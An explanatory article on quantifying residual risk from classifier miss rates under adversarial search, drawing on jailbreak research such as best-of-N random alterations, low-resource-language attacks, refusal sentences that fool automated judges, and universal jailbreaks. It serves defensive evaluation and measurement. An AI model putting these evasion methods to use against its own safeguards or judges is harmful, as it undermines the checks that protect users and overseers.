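# Estimating residual risk from a classifier's miss rate when attackers can search for evasions

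## What a miss rate is and why an adversary changes its meaning

A content classifier is a program that reads an input, such as an email, an image or a request to an AI model, and scores how likely it is to belong to an unwanted category like spam or instructions for making a weapon. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any input that scores above it. Email providers filter spam this way, and AI companies screen both users' requests to a language model and the model's answers. Like classifiers, airport checkpoints and security audits sort what arrives and let through some share of what they should stop. Operators, auditors and regulators want to know how much harm to expect from these misses. That harm is fairly easy to estimate when harmful inputs arrive at random, but much harder when the people behind them are trying to get through.

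### Four outcomes and two rates

A classifier makes an error when it passes a harmful input, which is a miss (also called a false negative), or blocks a harmless one, which is a false positive. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful inputs, and the false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless inputs. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false positives. A classifier could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so a miss rate should be reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

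A fictional AI service receives a million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones in a month. Its classifier has a miss rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,990 | 10 (misses) | 10,000 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 (false positives) | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

About ten harmful requests pass. The 0.1% is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Of the 995,010 requests that pass, only about one in 100,000 is harmful. The 0.1% is also an average over a fixed set of test cases, so ten is a sound forecast only if the month's harmful requests resemble those cases and each sender tries only once.

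### From a rate to a risk

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. To turn that into a number, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as expected harm. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) It combines how many attempts people make in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed given the time the person making it will put in, and how much damage a success does. It then subtracts the harm that would have occurred with no AI model available, since an answer that anyone can find in a library adds little.

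Of these, a miss rate supplies only part of the chance of success, and only indirectly. Ten requests that get past the classifier are a nuisance if each yields an insulting poem, but could be a disaster if one yields the missing step in a weapons project. The risk also depends on who the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues build their case around novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The risk from a state laboratory would need a different estimate, even against the same classifier.

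### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose that the 10,000 harmful requests come from 10,000 people, one each, and that all of them accept the result. Ten get through.

Suppose each person now tries ten times without using what the earlier tries revealed, which is blind search with an attempt budget of ten. If every try has the same independent 0.1% chance of getting through, about 100 people succeed instead of ten. But the original ten misses might have come from ten peculiar requests that always pass, while the other 9,990 never do. In that case, repeating the same requests still lets only ten people through, even though the classifier has the same 0.1% miss rate.

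Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without disguising them. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half succeeded, by the strictest-sounding of the study's three scoring methods. The 50% is rough, though still far from zero, because some of the answers were incoherent and taking the best of 100 gives the scorer more chances to count a failure as a success by mistake.

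An average can hide this kind of weakness completely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports results from repeatedly sampling answers from Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. The name of the measure should therefore include the number of tries. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful goals that attackers reach at least once within N attempts per goal. It counts goals rather than attempts, which the phrase "attack success rate" somewhat obscures.

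The estimate becomes even less accurate when people learn from refusals. The sender learns something about where the boundary lies from each refusal and uses it to guide the next try. The 0.1% then applies only to the first try, and the chance of getting through rises afterwards at a pace that no fixed test set can measure. If it doubled with every refusal (an arbitrary pace, chosen for the arithmetic), about 7,200 of the 10,000 people would get through within ten tries.

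Senders may also choose what to ask for. Suppose the harmful requests divide evenly into 100 topics, and the classifier catches everything in 99 of them and misses 10% in the last. The overall miss rate is again 0.1%, but if all 10,000 senders move to the weak topic, about 1,000 requests pass. An attacker who wants to cause any kind of trouble can choose the topic where the classifier is weakest, while one who needs a specific answer has to get past the classifier on that topic.

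One person can find an evasion, meaning a harmful input that the detector passes, and share it with thousands, so the number of people who search does not determine the number who succeed. The worst case for a language model is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most of the requests that the safeguards should block. The expected number of successes may then be a poor guide, since the likely outcomes are very few or very many. The risk depends on whether anyone finds such a method, how far it spreads, and how long the exposure window lasts, from when attackers have the method until the operator blocks it.

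Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a criminal who found a way to draw on other people's accounts at a large British bank's cash machines. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to change how its machines worked. Clymer and colleagues expect something similar after AI models are released, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Many of them may publish what they find without intending serious harm.

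### Random failure and adversarial failure

All four changes alter who or what selects the inputs. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) makes this comparison with reliability engineering, the study of how often machines and programs fail in use. It treats a fault as a region in the space of possible inputs, and the system fails whenever an input lands in that region. In ordinary use, the inputs depend on circumstances, and the failure rate follows from how often they land there. Under attack, attackers choose some of the inputs, so a very small region can account for most of the failures.

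For random failure, the average is the right measure. A checkpoint that misses one forgotten penknife in a thousand will go on missing about one in a thousand. For adversarial failure, the weakest point an attacker can reach matters most. Anderson and Needham call the first situation programming Murphy's computer, which goes wrong in the ordinary way, and the second programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. According to McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003), research on fault tolerance assumes that faults are independent random events, whereas security research assumes that they depend on one another because one intruder causes them. A system that passes one community's test of survivability can therefore fail the other's.

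Littlewood and colleagues also proposed measuring the effort an attacker spends before the first breach, instead of the time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, which is poor evidence that it would resist an attack. Effort includes money and skill as well as hours, and an attacker can spend some of it practising on a different system.

Whether an attacker can reach a weakness matters as much as how severe it is. A flaw that nobody finds causes no harm, and some stay hidden for years. Anderson and Needham cite published security protocols whose errors took 12 and 17 years to come to light. Assuming that every attacker immediately finds the worst flaw is therefore too pessimistic. However, defenders of language models cannot easily determine which flaws an attacker could reach. Research on image classifiers typically limited attackers to small changes to a given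 picture. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find no such natural limit for language models, because any text might draw out a harmful answer.

The average is still somewhat useful, because many people who send harmful requests are idle, curious or easily discouraged, and the figure of ten in 10,000 may be about right for them. An estimate can treat them separately from the few who persist.

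### What counts as a success

A spam filter fails when spam reaches the inbox, which anyone can check. A language model returns free text, so a person or model, called the judge, has to decide whether that text counts as a failure, and judges disagree by large margins.

The crudest kind of grader searches the answer for phrases of refusal and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to various jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrase search overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. Their own scoring method gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is.

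Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score the same eight attacks on three models. The attack that used little-spoken languages had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by phrase search, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model that followed Souly's criteria. It ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Another attack had a success rate of 0% under the trained classifier but 37.3% under Souly's criteria for usefulness. The translations make the 96.0% figure hard to believe, but without independent human labels the study cannot establish which judge is right in general.

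Judge errors distort the measured success rate most when true successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose attackers truly succeed in 0.1% of cases, and a fairly good judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, roughly eleven times too high, and more than nine in ten of the apparent successes are errors. Judge errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which uses the judge as its filter will get a perfect score, however many successful attacks the judge misses.

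The requests used to test attacks also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics and found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break the provider's rules. Two were plainly acceptable and seven were borderline, so a high attack success rate on such requests is not evidence of danger.

For estimating risk, an attack should count as a success if the answer brings the attacker closer to the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a defence against universal jailbreaks, requires an answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, and also grades it on technical depth and concrete steps. Clymer and colleagues use a continuous scale, from "not helpful at all" to as helpful as the same model without safeguards. A scale suits risk estimation better than a yes-or-no grade because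 a partial answer can still save an attacker weeks.

An evasion that yields nonsense therefore does no harm yet, and such evasions are common. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. The models they tested are now old, and a stronger model may remain capable enough to help an attacker despite this loss, so the loss is weak protection. Testers should still record useless evasions, because they reveal gaps in the filter that a patient attacker can build on.

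### The order of work

In the first step of the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably along with the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly want a definition of success, a distribution of goals and a description of the attacker's resources before anyone quotes a rate.

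Each step of the estimate needs the result of the one before. The analyst first measures the miss rate and its uncertainty on inputs that represent the threat, then adjusts for attackers who try repeatedly, and then for attackers who learn from their attempts. If there are several detectors in sequence, the analyst combines their miss rates without assuming that they fail independently. The next step is to weigh the evidence from audits and red teams (testers who act as attackers on the defender's behalf) by how hard they searched compared with the expected attackers. Finally, the analyst records the residual risk with its assumptions and revises it as new jailbreaks appear.

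## Measuring the miss rate and its uncertainty

A measured miss rate depends on which harmful inputs the analyst chose, how accurately people labelled them and where the operator set the threshold. Even if all three are sound, a test with no misses is consistent with a range of true miss rates, and that range is wide if the test was small.

### Choosing and labelling the inputs

A miss rate is an average over the test inputs, so it changes with their mix. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested detectors for language models on 100 harmful requests from each of 11 categories, such as cyber attacks and self-harm. Equal numbers make the categories easy to compare, but real attacks won't be spread so evenly. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each category's miss rate by the share of attacks they expect there and adding the results. If a detector misses 1% in ten categories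 and 30% in the eleventh, the equal-weight average is 3.6%. If half of all attacks fall in the eleventh category, the weighted average is 15.5%.

Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline requests, so their rates apply only to clear cases.

The measured miss rate also depends on where the test inputs came from. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful requests, far more than any other detector. The researchers found this suspicious because another Mistral model had written part of the test set. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase those 380 requests, the Mistral detector's detection rate fell to 94%, roughly doubling its measured miss rate from 3% to 6%. No other detector's score changed much.

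Labelling errors distort the measured miss rate most when the detector is good. Suppose a detector truly misses 0.1% of harmful inputs, but 1% of the test inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless. The detector correctly passes those, the analyst counts them as misses, and the measured miss rate is about 1.1%. Two BELLS-O researchers therefore approved every request in this set. Rereading every apparent miss is an extra check that takes little work, since a good detector produces few of them.

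### Setting the threshold

How much a lower threshold costs in false positives depends heavily on how rare harmful inputs are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Let b be the base rate (the share of all inputs that are harmful), d the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and f the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of flags that are true:

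share of flags that are true = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that 10 in every million requests to a fictional service are harmful, and that its operator can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 5% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
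| High | 20% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

At the medium threshold, about 1% of flags are true. Catching all ten harmful requests would barely change that percentage, because there would still be a thousand false flags.

Axelsson's example was a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. With perfect detection, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 means that 66% of alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, the share is about 2%, even with perfect detection.

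Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He had no such experiments from computer security, so the 50% is a rough guide. If human reviewers start approving flagged items without checking them, the system as a whole misses more than the detector does. If the system blocks automatically, false alarms block harmless users, whose complaints push the operator towards a higher threshold. Residual risk therefore depends on the miss rate at the threshold the operator will actually keep.

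A newer model may still have this trade-off. When Waibl and colleagues used general-purpose language models to detect jailbreaks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless requests in a jailbreak-like disguise, compared with 15.9% for the earlier GPT-5.2. But it also caught fewer attacks, 86.4% compared with 90.5%, which looks more like a higher threshold for flagging than better detection.

### From a count to an interval

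Suppose n independent tests produce k misses. The exact 95% upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the miss rate p at which a test of this size would produce k or fewer misses only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) returns p.

With no misses, only the first term remains, and (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a particular side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, and the same question applies to a detector's test.

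Three thousand clean tests therefore still allow a miss rate of 0.1%. The bound rises quickly if a few misses turn up:

| Misses in 3,000 tests | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in a million, an analyst needs about three million tests without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If a person spends two minutes checking each input, three million inputs take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. A lower standard of proof doesn't help much: 90% confidence still needs 2.3 million clean tests, and 99% needs 4.6 million. Claims of one in a million therefore have to rest on something besides counting. (Red-team hours without a success give a similar bound, but on successes per hour of searching.)

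These figures assume independent tests, but test sets for language models often violate that assumption. One collection in BELLS-O contains 9,069 prompts, all variations on ten harmful requests and one harmless one. Suppose an analyst builds 3,000 tests from 100 requests in 30 versions each and sees no misses. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1% if the versions behave independently, but about 3% if all 30 versions of a request always pass or fail together, because the analyst then effectively has only 100 tests. With no misses, the analyst can't tell which bound is closer to the truth, so it's safer to report both.

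False positive rates need an interval as well. Qwen3Guard, the best specialised detector in BELLS-O for plain harmful requests, flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if ten requests in a million were harmful, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The researchers repeated the run five times, which shows how stable the verdicts are but adds no new requests.

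### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the test asks whether a language model gave harmful help, the judge's mistakes enter the count. An analyst can run Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured rate backwards to remove them. Let m be the measured rate, t the true rate, h the judge's hit rate and f its false alarm rate. Then m = h × t + f × (1 − t), and solving for t gives the correction:

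t = (m − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. An analyst estimates h and f by having people label a sample of the answers the model graded.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides realistic values by comparing its automated judge with human labels on 400 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts, so h is 0.764 and f is 0.023. If a judge with these error rates measures a success rate of 20%, the corrected rate is about 24%. If it measures 3%, the corrected rate is about 0.9%. The same judge can therefore understate high success rates and overstate low ones, and its two errors cancel when the rate is near 9%.

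At the low rates that matter most for strong safeguards, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make the correction badly wrong. In the earlier example, the judge had a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and it measured 1.09% when the true rate was 0.1%. The formula recovers the 0.1% if the analyst knows the exact false alarm rate, but it gives 0.2% if they assume 0.9% and a slightly negative rate if they assume 1.1%. To estimate a 1% false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 failed attempts. Reading every answer that the judge marked as a success takes far less work, since there would be only about 109 in 10,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the successes that the judge missed, so people should also read a random sample of the rest.

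*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured how much judges can differ on the same material. Gao ran four automated judges on 596 answers, each labeled by three people, and used the majority label as the truth. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real. The success rates in the last column are calculated from Gao's figures.

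| Judge | Precision | Hit rate | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

All four judges graded the same answers, so a defence that looks broken when graded by the first judge could look strong when graded by the last. Gao tested no frontier model as a judge and didn't tune the grading instructions, so the worst hit rates may be a poor guide to how better judges would perform.

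Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well on his data, turning 53% into 44%. But precision depends on the base rate, just as the share of true flags does in Axelsson's argument. Gao's data imply that the judge has a false alarm rate of about 16%. If only 1% of attacks truly succeeded, the reported success rate would be about 17%, and multiplying by 0.835 would reduce it only to 14%. Anyone who uses this correction has to measure precision again on each new set of answers.

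The full formula also becomes less reliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines how the formula's error grows as h − f shrinks. The variance grows in proportion to 1/(h − f)², and the error from any mismatch between the labelled sample and the answers under test grows in proportion to 1/(h − f). For the Qwen2.5-3B judge, h − f is only about 0.05, which multiplies the effect of a mismatch nearly twentyfold.

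Such mismatches are common, because attacks change the style of a model's answers. Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers and left the harm intact. This alone reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels across several attacks and models and found that four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was harsh because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excluded many plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But an analyst would count these flagged answers as successful attacks, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary text is poor evidence of its accuracy on attacks.

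### An early comparison of commercial detectors

Companies that build on language models can buy or download ready-made detectors. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five of them with BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. For comparison, it also tested general-purpose language models, given a short instruction to label each request as harmful or benign.

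The test set had 990 direct requests, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful, with 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. More than 5,000 further prompts presented requests in some disguise. GPT-4 made the first labels, and human reviewers had to agree on the borderline and harmful ones. The table gives detection rates for harmful requests and false positive rates for direct harmless ones. (The paper's summary table appears to have the two detection headings reversed, so the columns here follow its results by category.)

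| Detector | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general-purpose | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-purpose | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

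LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such tools detect the surface features of known jailbreaks, not the meaning of the request. The comparison is somewhat unfair to tools designed only to detect jailbreaks. In a post on the work, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers reply that a misuse filter must handle both kinds of request in practice. They also acknowledge that vendors may accept more misses to avoid false positives.

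The overall BELLS score obscures much of this. Half of it comes from avoiding false positives, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.5, compared with 0.70 for LLM Guard. The results by category are more useful but rest on small samples. GPT-4 caught all 30 direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the upper bound on its miss rate for these requests is still 9.5%. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it made the first labels.

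The researchers ran these tests in January and February 2025, and the ranking is out of date. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and the best general-purpose model caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. General-purpose models kept an advantage on jailbreaks, mainly because the specialised detectors flagged so many harmless requests. Lakera Guard this time caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests disguised in similar ways.

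### Certified miss rates

An operator who tries many settings and keeps the one with the fewest misses is partly selecting for luck. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for detectors made from a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow each input. The method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the miss rate below a chosen target with 90% confidence.

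Their simpler procedure uses training data to write 20 versions of the instructions, then tests them all on a separate certification set. It calculates the exact binomial upper bound for each version and divides the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the 20, so each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence. One certification set had only 149 attacks. With a target miss rate of 10%, a single version fixed in advance could miss up to nine of them and pass, but with 20 candidates, a version could miss no more than five. A second procedure rewrites the instructions in response to earlier certification results, and limits how much it learns from the certification set so that the guarantee stays valid.

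The team tested two models as detectors on two collections of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. With targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, that made 12 combinations. The simpler procedure certified no version in four of them, while the second certified one in all 12. Every certified version stayed within its target on fresh test data. The team also re-split one dataset 50 times and ran the second procedure on each split. At a target of 20%, it certified a version in 49 of the 50 splits, and all 49 met the target on the test data.

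Those targets are much looser than the miss rates in earlier examples. Certifying a rate of 0.1% at the same 90% confidence would require about 2,300 attacks without a miss, even for a single version fixed in advance, but the largest certification set had only 903 attacks.

The guarantee also assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the distribution that supplied the certification set. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the guarantee, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector. More test data from the same distribution would not fix this. Suppose a detector misses everything in one region of possible inputs, and each test input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from that region. A test set of 3,000 inputs has about a 74% chance of containing none from the region. The analyst would then correctly report an upper bound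 of 0.1% on the miss rate, while an attacker who found the region would get through every time.

Real detectors have regions like this. For one of the 13 disguising techniques in BELLS-O, the median detection rate across all detectors was 11.6%. An attacker who uses only that technique therefore faces a typical miss rate of about 88%, regardless of the average over all techniques.

Jawad and colleagues also tested conditions their guarantee doesn't cover, by giving a simulated attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. One set of instructions, produced by a standard optimiser with no limit on misses, let through 37% of attacks in the ordinary test. With 40 variants per attack, at least one variant got through for 80% of the attacks. The version certified at 10% let through no more than 7% of the attacks even after 100 variants, although two successes in 30 leave an upper bound of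 about 20%. That version also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test set.

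## Calculating the effect of repeated attempts

A miss rate is the chance that one attempt gets through, but an attacker with N attempts needs only one to succeed. If every attempt has the same chance, a simple formula converts the miss rate into the chance of at least one success. In practice, some goals are far harder to reach than others, which can make the formula badly wrong. The estimates below assume blind search, so an attacker who learns from refusals may do better.

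### Equal and independent attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At a miss rate of p = 0.1%, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, a 63% chance in 1,000, and near certainty in 10,000. When N × p is small, the chance of success is close to N × p, so doubling the number of attempts, N, roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 attempts and, by the rule of three, 95% after about 3,000.

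### Goals of unequal difficulty

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested blind search against the leading models of the time. They sent each model up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. An automated judge flagged possible successes, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

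Those two figures don't fit the simple formula. If all the requests were equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5%, and practically every request would succeed within 10,000 attempts, but 22% did not.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula in which each goal has its own success rate θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across goals, θ follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) and mean α / (α + β). When α is small, many goals have success rates close to zero.

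A goal with rate θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over all goals gives the share still unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (from 0 to 1) (1 − θ)^N × θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dθ

Here B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The two powers of (1 − θ) combine, which leaves another Beta integral with β + N in place of β:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

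The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and spreadsheets provide its logarithm as GAMMALN. When N is much larger than β, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls as a power of N:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The table compares goals that all have a 0.1% success rate with goals that follow Beta(0.2, 199.8), which has the same mean.

| Attempts per goal | All goals at 0.1% | Beta(0.2, 199.8) |
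|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

The last column uses the exact formula. The power-law approximation would give a negative success rate at 100 attempts, because N is still smaller than β.

The two columns diverge because a few easy goals account for most of the 0.1% average success rate. In this Beta distribution, about 1.3% of goals have a success rate above 1%, half have a rate below about 0.01%, and a fifth have a rate below one in a million. The attacker succeeds on the easy goals early, and the hard ones remain. After j failures on a goal, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + j). This chance falls from 0.1% at the start to 0.017% after 1,000 failures and 0.002% after 10,000, because each failure is evidence that the goal is hard. Breaking 95% of the goals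 would take about 640 million attempts on each, compared with 3,000 if all goals were equally hard.

An α of 0.2 is realistic for at least one model. Hughes and colleagues' two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply an exponent of about 0.21 between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

However, the lower figures apply only to an attacker who pursues a single goal. An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the goals, and picks one at random for each attempt, has the average 0.1% chance each time. The middle column of the table then applies again, giving a 63% chance of a success within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues derive this case too. This attacker doesn't need to know which goals are easy, only to avoid using every attempt on a hard one. An attacker who does know, and picks a goal from the easiest 1.3%, has at least an even chance of success within 70 attempts.

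The Beta column therefore applies to an attacker who needs one particular answer, and the middle column to an attacker who would accept any answer. An attacker who needs several specific answers has to obtain even the hardest one to get.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts on every goal takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues tested whether a small sample could predict the results of many more attempts. They used the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, for 12 combinations in total. For each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts per request and treated the results as ground truth. They then drew 100 attempts per request, predicted ASR@1000 from those alone, and repeated this five times.

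The method first finds the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. It then takes the unbroken share after n attempts and extends it to N:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

In one combination α was about 0.37, so ten times as many attempts should multiply the unbroken share by 0.43. The method predicted an ASR@1000 of 89.4%, and the measured value was 92.6%.

Across the 12 combinations, the predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66, as its abstract states.) The baseline took each request's success rate in the 100 attempts as exact and applied the simple formula to it. It treated a request that never succeeded as unbreakable, even though a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the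 time.

The exponent also matters for comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text did better on the first attempt than random alterations of the request. By 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead, and at 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random alterations and 0.16 for the trained model. A smaller α means slower growth, although one passage in the paper says the opposite. A red team that ranks attacks by their first attempt could therefore drop the one that a patient attacker could do the most damage with.

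When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more requests is usually better than testing each one more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Their "truth" is still the verdict of an automated judge, and false alarms add up over repeated attempts. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate of the judge in *AI Security Leaderboard*, 100 failed attempts at a goal have a 90% chance of producing at least one false success, if the errors are independent. Using two different judges, Feng and colleagues got 97.6% and 88.0% for the same attack's ASR@1000. An accurate forecast of a judge's verdicts therefore may not be an accurate forecast of real successes.

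### Where the power law comes from

The Beta distribution is convenient, but the power law doesn't depend on it. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had already explained why averages over many goals behave this way. They reanalysed Hughes and colleagues' data and confirmed that each individual request follows the simple formula, so its chance of survival shrinks exponentially. They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success rates near zero behaves like θ^(b−1).

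After N attempts, most of the unbroken goals are those with a success rate θ below about 1/N. If the density of θ near zero behaves like θ^(b−1), the share of goals below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b). The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest goals, which a small test measures least accurately.

The theorem also predicts when the power law fails. Hughes and colleagues found that success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request against that model succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

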